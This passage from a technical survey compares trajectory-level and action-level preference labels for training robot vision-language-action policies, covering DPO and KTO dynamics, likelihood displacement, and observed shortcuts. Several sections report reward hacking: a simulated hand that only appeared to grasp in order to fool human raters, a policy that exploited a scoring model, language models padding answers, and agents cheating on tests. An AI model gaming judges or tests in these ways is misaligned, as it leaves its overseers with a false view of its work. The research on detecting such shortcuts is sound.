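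DPO prevents this trick if both attempts in a pair start with the cup in the same place, because a change tied to the cup's position then affects both. But DPO still saturates, and the factor that scales its gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.08 by the time the gap between the two summed log-ratios reaches 25.

With action-level labels, each action has its own sigmoid, so the actions no longer saturate together, and progress on the reach does not change the gradient for the grasp. In the left-right example, a judge would also mark the good commands in the failed attempts as desirable, and widening the curves would raise the loss on those commands. Ordinary actions would still outnumber decisive ones, so most of the training signal would come from commands the policy already handles well.

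### Chance correlations

If 25 of 50 attempts succeed, and 25 of the 50 have a property of the motion that doesn't affect the outcome, such as a high elbow, the standard error of the difference in success rate between attempts with and without that property is about 0.14.

A gap of 0.4 would be remarkable for one property chosen in advance, but a recorded motion has many properties, such as its speed at each stage, the angle of the wrist and the length of pauses. Among 200 independent, irrelevant properties, the largest gap is typically about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.4. One of them will therefore appear to raise the success rate from 30% to 70%, which is twice the real effect of the useful action considered earlier.

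This is mainly a problem with small datasets. The largest accidental gap shrinks to about 0.2 with 200 attempts and to about 0.1 with 800. The number of properties matters much less; 2,000 properties in fifty attempts would give a gap of about 0.5.

The arithmetic shows only that the data will contain a misleading pattern. Whether a policy learns it depends on the network and the training method, but the trajectory-level loss seems likely to favour patterns that last for a whole attempt. A high elbow affects all fifty commands, so it contributes fifty log-ratios to the sum, while an equally predictive detail of the grasp contributes one.

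Accurate action-level labels weaken such habits. If 49 of the 50 commands in each failed attempt are sound, commands with a high elbow are nearly always labelled desirable, in failures as well as successes. The gap of 0.4 in success rate becomes a gap of 0.008 in the rate of desirable labels. But finer labels only locate the fault and don't add independent examples of it, so the data still contain only 25 good examples and 25 bad ones at the grasp. Two hundred irrelevant properties of the grasp would again produce an accidental gap of about 0.4.

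### When the label matches who was in control

A robotics team may take its desirable examples from a human operator and its undesirable ones from the policy. Xia and colleagues mark the policy's actions just before a human takeover as undesirable. If a team using such a rule also marks the human's corrections as desirable, the label matches who was controlling the robot. The policy could then separate the two sets by speed or smoothness. This is an inference from how such a dataset is built and would need a test on a real robot.

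Suppose the operator moves the arm at 4 cm per second on average and the policy at 6 cm per second, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off at 5 cm per second correctly identifies who issued a single command 84% of the time. Averaging the speed over ten commands raises this to 99.9%, if the speeds vary independently. The policy would lower its loss by slowing down everywhere, whether or not it had learned where to grip.

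The reference policy does little to prevent this shortcut. It tends to assign low probability to human-style commands, so their log-ratios can rise a lot. Raising a command's probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to its log-ratio, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69.

Slower motion might also improve some grasps, so a higher success rate after training would not rule out this shortcut. A better check is to add failed human attempts and successful policy attempts, which break the link between the label and the controller. Action-level labels also break this link if a judge marks the policy's sound commands as desirable, but labelling each action by who was in control would recreate the problem.

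### Suppression without direction

An undesirable label lowers the probability of one behaviour without specifying a replacement. Other behaviours gain whatever probability this one loses.

Consider a policy that chooses a tilted grasp 50% of the time, a pinch at the cup's edge 40% of the time and a centred grip 10% of the time. Only the centred grip works, and the data contain only failed tilted grasps. The policy computes a score $z_j$ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities $p_j$ with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{z_j}$. If training adjusts these scores directly, a small step of size $\eta$ against the tilted grasp $b$ changes them by

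$$\Delta z_b=-\eta\,(1-p_b), \qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j \quad \text{for every other option } j$$

Scores rise more for alternatives that are already more likely. When the tilted grasp has fallen to 5%, the pinch has risen to 89% and the centred grip has dropped to 6%. The centred grip would have reached 19% if the two alternatives had kept their original four-to-one ratio.

Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even a language model's desired outputs less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, where penalising improbable sequences concentrates probability on the most probable one.

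Action-level labels don't prevent squeezing. For a single undesirable action, KTO's coefficient changes the size of each step but not its direction, so the three probabilities follow the same path. A desirable label on a centred grip in the same situation would help, because it would raise the probability of the correct action.

#### Likelihood displacement

Each DPO pair includes a preferred response, but training can lower that response's probability as well as the rejected one's. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 10, the gap between them grows by 8 and the loss falls. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability during successful training. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good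 as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A policy can lower a preference loss without learning the task even when training uses only one prompt and one-word answers. In one set of experiments, training a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

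Razin and colleagues trace the problem to similarity between the two responses. A language model represents each word by a vector, and training on a pair raises the probability of words whose vectors align with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes much of what they share. The difference can then point towards words with unrelated or even opposite meanings.

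For longer responses they measure similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the internal vectors from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means greater similarity. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred responses' probability fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict how much it fell.

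Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

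If this carries over to robots, two attempts that differ only in the angle of the grasp may cause the most displacement because they are so similar, even though they give the clearest evidence about the angle.

Later papers propose other causes of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similar pairs, the initial round of fine-tuning, limited model capacity and the squeezing effect among the proposed explanations. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes displacement to oversized gradients from easy negatives, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to negative gradients enlarging errors along the most sharply curved directions of the loss. These accounts may be compatible. Similarity could determine which pairs cause displacement, the size and direction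 of the gradient could determine how severe it is, and the softmax could determine where the probability goes. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long responses.

The harm displacement does depends on the task. Razin and colleagues think it is often benign in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* links it to DPO's poor results in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. Grasping a cup is probably more like mathematics, because most possible motions fail. Suppression can also help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that, later in training, it helped shape behaviour outside the training distribution, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

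#### Suppression under KTO

Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work, and their result about pairs doesn't apply directly to unpaired labels. But Ethayarajh and colleagues note a related risk, that the policy may learn to make undesirable outputs less likely whatever the input. A robot that often closed its gripper too soon on the left of the table might become less likely to close it anywhere.

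KTO's reference point, $z_0$, guards better against raising commands' probabilities regardless of the situation than against lowering them. Suppose half the commands in a training batch are undesirable, and training has lowered their log-ratios by 5 in every situation while leaving the others unchanged. The average log-ratio over mismatched pairs is then about −2.5. KTO replaces negative estimates with zero, so the full reduction of 5 counts towards lowering the loss. If training had instead raised the desirable half's log-ratios by 5 in every situation, $z_0$ would be about 2.5 and would cancel half the gain.

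The flattening of the sigmoid lets easy actions satisfy the sum, but it also protects the policy by limiting suppression. The push on an undesirable example fades as its log-ratio falls. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, so that the push never faded, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. Unchecked suppression could explain the drop, but the change also removed the limit on desirable examples.

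In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) used KTO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter language model after discarding 99% of the desirable responses and reweighting the rest to balance the two labels. The model won only 22.56% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses and produced many repeated, meaningless tokens. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses instead, it won 48.33%. Both runs gave heavy weight to a small set of examples, so reweighting alone can't explain the difference. A shortage of desirable examples seems to do more harm than a shortage of undesirable ones.

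KTO also had trouble with the full dataset. Average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and the win rate fell by 6.64%. Guo and colleagues suspect that updates on other examples pushed the probability of some desirable responses so low that they reached the flat end of the sigmoid and could not recover, but they did not test this separately. With $\beta$ tuned for each method, KTO still clearly beat DPO in this setting.

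Their remedy is to keep the policy closer to the reference policy. They show that the DPO loss is equivalent to a loss with two parts: a term that raises or lowers the probabilities of labelled responses, and a regulariser that discourages uneven departures from the reference. Standard DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled responses. If it covered every possible response, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses would change by the same factor at the optimum. In the three-grasp example, the probabilities of the pinch and the centred grip would keep their ratio of four to one.

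Computing that regulariser in full is impractical, so Guo and colleagues group all unlabelled responses into one. This fixes the group's total probability but not how it is divided among the responses, so the centred grip could still lose probability to the pinch. With 1% of the desirable responses, their method at first did even worse than KTO, winning 5.57% of comparisons. Strengthening the regulariser raised this to 57.21%, while raising $\beta$, even a hundredfold, did not solve the problem.

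How a loss measures distance from the reference policy also affects displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that this measure must meet a certain condition to resist displacement. A loss designed to meet the condition reduced displacement in experiments, but the paper does not prove that meeting it is sufficient.

### Situations outside the recordings

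Training evaluates the policy in situations recorded in the dataset. When the robot acts on its own, each command changes the next situation, so small errors can lead it into situations the dataset doesn't cover.

Suppose that, at each of 39 reaching steps, the policy's preferred command is 1 mm to the left of the recorded one. If the bell curve for that movement has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the error lowers each command's log-probability by 0.02. Over the whole reach, the log-ratios fall by a total of 0.78, which raises the trajectory-level KTO loss from 0.5 to only 0.52. On the real robot, uncorrected errors would add up to 39 mm, enough to miss the cup's rim. The loss rises so little because it evaluates every command from the recorded position, which doesn't include the drift from earlier errors.

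The loss depends only on what the policy does in recorded situations. If no recorded attempt reached the position the robot is in after missing the cup, a policy that moves back towards the cup and one that closes its gripper on air could have exactly the same loss. This applies to both trajectory-level and action-level labels, since labelling every recorded action still leaves unrecorded situations without labels. The log-ratio and $z_0$ also use recorded situations, so they don't keep the policy close to the reference elsewhere.

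Recording and labelling new attempts by the current policy would cover more of the situations it reaches. An intervention can add examples of recovery. Both help by adding new situations, which finer labels on the old data could not do.

### How the mechanisms could produce one fixed motion

The five mechanisms could reinforce one another. Suppose the cup usually stands near the middle of the table, and a slow reach to the middle is common among the successes. Every command contributes to that motion, so making it more likely raises many log-ratios at once, and the loss flattens before the grasp has improved. Training on failed attempts lowers the probability of other reaches, and squeezing moves much of that probability to the most common one. If the policy then collects the next round of data, most new attempts will repeat the same motion and give little evidence about alternatives.

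The robot could end up making the same reach wherever the cup is, which only a test with the cup moved would expose. Ren and Sutherland suggest that fine-tuning may similarly lead language models to keep repeating similar simple phrases. For robots, this sequence is a prediction from the mechanisms that a controlled experiment would need to confirm.

The reference policy and $z_0$ generally help. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, removing $z_0$ lowered a model's score on school mathematics problems from 53.5% to 49.5%. Replacing the reference policy with a uniform one, and adjusting the weight on desirable examples, lowered it to 47.5%. These scores don't show which mechanisms the two terms counteract, so the last column below is inferred mostly from the form of the loss. The middle column assumes accurate labels. If a judge mislabels examples, a policy may also learn to exploit those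 mistakes.

| Mechanism | Effect of accurate action-level labels | Effect of the reference policy and $z_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy actions satisfy the sum | Remove the shared saturation, though easy actions remain the majority | Little, because many small changes can stay close to the reference |
| Chance correlation | Weaken habits that run through an attempt, but not coincidences at the decisive action | Limit how strong a habit becomes, whether or not it is useful |
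| Label matches who was in control | Weaken the link if the judge ignores who was in control; otherwise leave it alone | Little, because human-style commands often have the most room to gain |
| Suppression without direction | Leave it alone, unless a good alternative has a desirable label in the same situation | Limit it through the sigmoid, but $z_0$ doesn't cancel blunt suppression; a fuller regulariser helps |
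| Situations outside the recordings | Leave it alone | None directly, because both use recorded situations |

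## Which shortcuts have been observed in trained policies?

Trained robots have opened the wrong drawer, reached for objects that were no longer there and ignored their instructions, and language models have padded their answers and cheated on tests. Most of these policies learned by imitation or from rewards, not from desirability labels, and almost none of the experiments varied only the resolution of the training signal.

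### Pushing instead of grasping

The robot case closest to training on trajectory-level labels comes from a simulator of two-armed robots. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, first trained a VLA to imitate demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a policy makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that earn more reward. An attempt earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

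$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and every action in the attempt shares that number. Li and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which left the robot freer to abandon the demonstrated motions.

In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the can was grasped, carried and put down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead, and its success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. It also learned to push in other tasks that involved placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and identified it by comparing the robot's motion with the demonstrations.

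Whether pushing is a shortcut in the sense used here depends on when it stops working. If the can only has to end up beside the pot, pushing is a legitimate and quicker solution. The simulator varied the clutter, lighting, background and table height, so the success rate already covers some changes of scene. A harder test would make pushing fail while grasping still works, for example by laying a low ridge across the table or swapping the can for a tall bottle that topples. A policy that went back to grasping would have learned to choose between two methods, while one that kept pushing would have learned a shortcut. The policy from before reinforcement learning should face the same test, in case it fails too. If the robot's owner also cares about spills or scratches, the problem is that the success label left out part of the goal.

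Li and colleagues attribute the pushing to the outcome-level reward, because pushing and grasping earn the same amount, whereas supervision of each step would have constrained the procedure. Whether it would have done so depends on how the judge labels actions. A judge who wanted the demonstrated procedure would mark the pushes undesirable, but one who labelled actions by their advantage would mark them desirable, since they raised the chance of success. Li and colleagues base their explanation on the form of the reward rather than on a comparison with a policy trained on action-level labels.

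Success-only rewards don't always produce narrow habits. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained on nine of ten tasks and tested on the tenth, repeating this for nine different held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on all nine held-out tasks. On one of them, picking up a bowl between a plate and a small dish, success rose from 43.3% to 71.8%. Further imitation training reduced success on most held-out tasks, often to zero.

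### Satisfying a mistaken judge

Unlike the pushing robot, which did what its label required, some policies have satisfied the judge without doing the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents on people's comparisons of video clips a second or two long. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The team added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Because the clips were so short, labels on whole attempts were not the cause. A judge labelling every command through the same camera would have had the same blind spot.

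In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied causal confusion, which is mistaking something that accompanies success for something that causes it. They fitted reward functions to preferences between trajectories in simulated tasks. The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences with very little error, but policies trained on them performed badly because training led the policies into situations that the preference data didn't cover. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing observations made the problem worse.

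In that work, the trained policy's poor performance revealed the problem, but more recent experiments show that a shortcut can spread while performance improves. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates attempts from camera images and the instruction. Success rose by 10.2 points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the same training used the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

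The pattern also appeared on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0% after training on true completion.

Robometer separates successes from failures well overall, because most failures make little progress and get low scores. But it barely distinguishes opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one. If a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the ideal result of training changes the probability $p(o)$ of each outcome $o$ to

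$$p'(o)\;\propto\; p(o)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}$$

where $R(o)$ is the outcome's score and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Suppose a policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, with scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.5, successes rise to 34% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the judge gives success the highest score.

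This rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. On a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training then raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise them in the other two. They fix this by scoring each attempt on images altered to put every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place. With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points.

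Because Luo and colleagues kept the task, starting policy and training algorithm the same, the judge's errors must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Finer feedback from the same mistaken judge didn't remove the shortcut. Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards predicted progress at every step instead of scoring only the end of the attempt, increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points, almost exactly as much as the single score did. The recipe also applies a penalty at each step and ends an attempt once the judge predicts success, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer feedback.

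Preferences between whole trajectories can even repair a faulty reward if the trajectories are well chosen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a policy on a hand-written reward, then collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a trusted reference policy. This pairing makes the preferences likely to expose behaviour that exploits the reward. They use the preferences to correct the reward, train a new policy on it, and repeat the process. On a set of benchmarks for reward exploitation, this needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The errors often lay in only a few transitions, although the preferences covered whole trajectories.

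### Replaying a motion when the scene changes

Robot policies also learn shortcuts when they are trained by imitation, without good-or-bad labels. When Xing and colleagues instructed three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can. The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories, in which the spoon task and the Coke task come from different laboratories' data. They had apparently learned to recognise the setting and perform the task that went with it.

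The explanation is statistical. Suppose a dataset combines equal numbers of recordings from two laboratories that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made a recording, and so narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link between the task $u$ and the viewpoint $v$ by their normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

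$H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, $I$ is the information that the two variables share, and $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within each laboratory's data. The link is perfect when each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint ($C = 0$), and falls to a third when each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints ($C = 8$).

This held in simulation, where shortcuts weakened when each part of the data became more varied or the two parts became more alike. However, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced one model's success on new combinations to zero.

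Xing and colleagues then tested a physical arm. They fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on one instruction recorded from viewpoint A and another recorded from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot tended to carry out the first, and success on such swapped combinations was 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, eliminated the shortcut and raised success to 75%. Artificially generated views from the other camera position reduced the shortcut and raised success to 55%. Neither method changed the labels.

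Similar problems long went unnoticed in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, because its tests repeat the training tasks with almost the same object positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on the original tests fell to near zero under some of these changes. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, it grasped the soup.

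*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of these policies on the original tasks, under two of the changes, and across all seven.

| Policy | Original | New camera view | New starting pose of the arm | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
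| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 55.2% | 31.2% | 68.4% |

Apart from RIPT-VLA, the policies in the table learned by imitation, as did those in the main tests by Xing and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. Imitation treats every recorded action as a separate desirable example, yet these policies still learned shortcuts. A training target for each action therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts, and coarse labels can't be the sole cause of them here. Because imitation offers no undesirable examples, these results don't show what a full set of action-level labels would do.

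*Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT using only the success or failure of each attempt. Its scores are close to those of OpenVLA-OFT in every column, so training on outcomes had little effect on the fragility. Outcome rewards probably do little to discourage a memorised motion that keeps succeeding in the training scenes.

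More varied data helped a great deal. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes, its score across the seven changes rose from 67.9% to about 80%, and its score with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Newer policies have narrowed the gap further. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across the seven changes and 98.2% on the original tasks, with π0.5, a successor to π0, 2.1 points behind on the altered scenes. The best current policies are therefore less fragile than the collapses of 2025 suggest, though ΔWAM doesn't fully solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

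### Acting on vision alone

In many robot datasets, the image is enough to predict the task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model with its instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. If each scene in the data is paired with only one instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss.

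Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a related imbalance in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. A demonstration with 200 frames contains 200 image-action pairs but only one instruction, so the data vary much less in language than in vision. To address this, they train a vision-only model to propose feasible actions, then a second model to choose among them according to the instruction.

Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT coped with reworded instructions by ignoring them. It had done suspiciously well on the reworded versions, so they gave it no instruction at all, and its performance on one group of LIBERO tasks barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often carried on with the original task.

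*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) turned the last of these tests into a benchmark. The benchmark gives policies a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. The paper's remedy compares the actions a policy predicts with and without the instruction, and amplifies the difference.

*Heed* (2026) changes the instruction while the robot is working. The VLA GR00T N1.7 completed only the old task in 52% of attempts when the change came 30% to 50% of the way through, and in 81% when it came 70% to 90% of the way through. The figures for π0.5 were lower, at 28% and 39%, but in these ranges the policies completed only the new task in less than 4% of attempts. Results from late changes are harder to interpret, because a robot that has almost finished the old task may complete it before it can respond.

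*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which a VLA's instruction overrides what the camera shows. A policy can respond to an instruction this way without understanding it. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, the word "red" had always accompanied a downward motion in training, so the word alone could trigger that motion even when the red object was at the top.

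### Padding and cheating by language models

For language models, the best-known shortcut is length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a label on a whole answer gives padding the same credit as useful content. In the KTO run that Guo and colleagues studied, average response length doubled during training while the win rate fell. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found strong length exploitation under DPO as well. They add a term to the loss:

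$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w)-\beta\, r(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.5, and the initial push on the policy falls from 0.5 to 0.38 (in units of $\beta$). The loss in effect attributes part of the preference to length. This improved win rates by up to 20% when they controlled for length.

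In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace part of DPO's reliance on length to its sum of token log-ratios. A longer answer contributes more terms to the sum, which distorts its implied reward. They sample the same number of tokens from both answers before summing the log-ratios, and report gains of 5% to 12% over DPO. The labels still cover whole answers, so the improvement comes from changing the loss rather than from finer labels.

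The bias has persisted in models that judge answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with versions that exaggerated one superficial feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. Models trained to predict human preferences chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time.

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also cheat. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or takes an action the rules forbid. Its automated monitor labels whole trajectories and single actions. The monitor can miss cases, so the cheating rates it produces are lower bounds. These rates don't show whether a model was trained on trajectory-level or action-level labels. Cheating also differs from reaching a correct answer through wrong steps, which may break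 no rule.

Adding finer-grained feedback produced a shortcut in one experiment. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) added a process reward for good intermediate behaviour, such as inspecting the video, to the outcome reward of a video-editing agent. The process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward began to fall after 30 updates, as the agent spent too many of its limited turns on the behaviour that earned the process reward.

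### Tests that expose a shortcut

A policy that replays one motion will pass any test in which that motion is still correct. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of trials with new backgrounds, which could mean that it recognises objects reliably or that it has memorised where they are. Moving the target distinguishes between these explanations because it changes the correct motion. Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target moved. Changing the requested object similarly tests whether a policy follows instructions.

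Even then, a lower success rate doesn't prove that the policy has learned a shortcut, since the new position may be harder to reach. The motion is better evidence. Suppose a tester moves the cup 10 cm and records where the gripper closes. If that point moves 9 cm, the policy is following the cup, though perhaps not accurately enough to grasp it. If it moves 1 cm, the reach is stereotyped. Zhou and colleagues saw the second pattern, with the arm still moving towards the object's old position after small displacements.

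Success rates can also hide progress. In the simulations by Xing and colleagues, policies stopped performing the wrong task before they could complete the right one. The success rate stayed at zero during that stage, and only a separate score for which task the robot attempted showed the improvement.

Testers can break a suspected link between two factors by recombining them, as Xing and colleagues did with viewpoints and instructions. Removing an input can also show what a policy depends on. The policies that Fei and colleagues tested failed almost completely when every camera image was black, but three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when only the fixed camera was blacked out. A new background or different lighting may therefore leave the most useful image almost unchanged.

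To show that a shortcut came from labelling whole trajectories rather than individual actions, an experimenter would have to train two policies on the same attempts, with the same judge and loss. One policy would learn from a single judgement of each attempt, copied to every action, and the other from a separate judgement of each action. The experimenter would then test both on scenes with moved objects and changed instructions, and run the disruption tests that some researchers already use after preference training.

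## What do experiments on robots show about the two kinds of label?

Two robot experiments reached opposite conclusions. GRAPE (2024) found that preferences between whole trajectories trained a better policy than preferences at each step. Action Preference Optimization (2025) found that labels on single actions worked better than comparisons of longer stretches. Neither experiment kept the attempts, judge and loss fixed while changing how much behaviour each label covered. In both cases, the team that proposed the winning method also set up the losing one.

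### Whole trajectories against single steps

Zhang and colleagues call GRAPE's loss trajectory-wise preference optimisation, or TPO. It is the DPO loss applied to the summed log-ratios of a preferred attempt $w$ and a rejected attempt $l$ that start from the same scene:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t r^{w}_t-\beta\sum_t r^{l}_t\Big)\Big]$$

The score that ranks the attempts for pairing combines whether they succeeded, the probability the policy assigned to them, and how well each stage avoided problems such as collisions. The datasets were small, with five attempts per task. For the physical robot, 75 attempts at 15 tasks yielded 30 trajectories for preference training.

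The starting policy was OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, fine-tuned on demonstrations. It succeeded in 32.3% of 300 physical trials across 30 tasks. Step-wise DPO raised this to 39.3% and TPO to 50.3%. In simulation, TPO's success rate was on average 33% higher than step-wise DPO's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the step-level preferences.

TPO's 11-point lead on the physical robot is 2.7 standard errors if the trials are independent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The cause of the lead is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe the rival method, step-wise DPO, as optimising "preferences defined at each step", and its performance depends on how accurate those preferences were. If the preferences merely repeated the outcome of each attempt at every step, step-wise DPO had no more information than TPO. If a weak judge supplied them, the experiment shows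 that accurate trajectory-level labels beat inaccurate step-level ones, which is little evidence about whether finer labels are better when accuracy is equal.

In GRAPE's simulation experiments, the average success rate was roughly 30% before preference training. Pairing a random success with a random failure raised it to 34.6%, while ranking attempts by the full score raised it to 43.1%. So about a third of the improvement came from success labels alone, and the rest came from a more informative ranking of whole attempts.

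The ranking also determines which faults the policy learns to avoid. In one test with an obstacle between a box and its destination, a policy trained on a ranking that emphasised task completion delivered the box but hit the obstacle. In physical tests, that kind of ranking lowered the collision rate from 53.3% to 38.6%, while a ranking that emphasised safety lowered it to 29.8%.

### Labels from human interventions

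Xia and colleagues get their action-level labels from interventions. Their method, Action Preference Optimization (APO), appeared at NeurIPS 2025 in *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*. They called it HAPO in earlier versions of the paper.

The ten actions before the operator takes over count as undesirable, while the operator's corrections and the rest of the attempt count as desirable. Each training batch is half expert actions, one quarter corrections and one quarter undesirable actions, so the rarer kinds always appear.

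The method also changes the weights in the KTO loss from example to example. Let $l_i$ be the distance between the command that the policy predicts and the recorded command. The weights are

$$w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j},\qquad \lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

where the sum runs over the batch. Take a batch of eight and set both constants to 5 for illustration. If all eight errors are equal, a desirable example gets a weight of 0.46 and an undesirable one 0.54. An example that accounts for half of the batch's total error gets 0.92 if it is desirable and 0.08 if it is undesirable. Training therefore concentrates on corrections that the policy still gets wrong and on mistakes that it still repeats.

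The reweighting addresses a problem with policies such as OpenVLA, which choose each command from a list of discrete tokens. A token's probability doesn't show how far the resulting motion is from the right one. The plain KTO loss can therefore penalise a command that misses by a millimetre as much as one that misses by ten centimetres.

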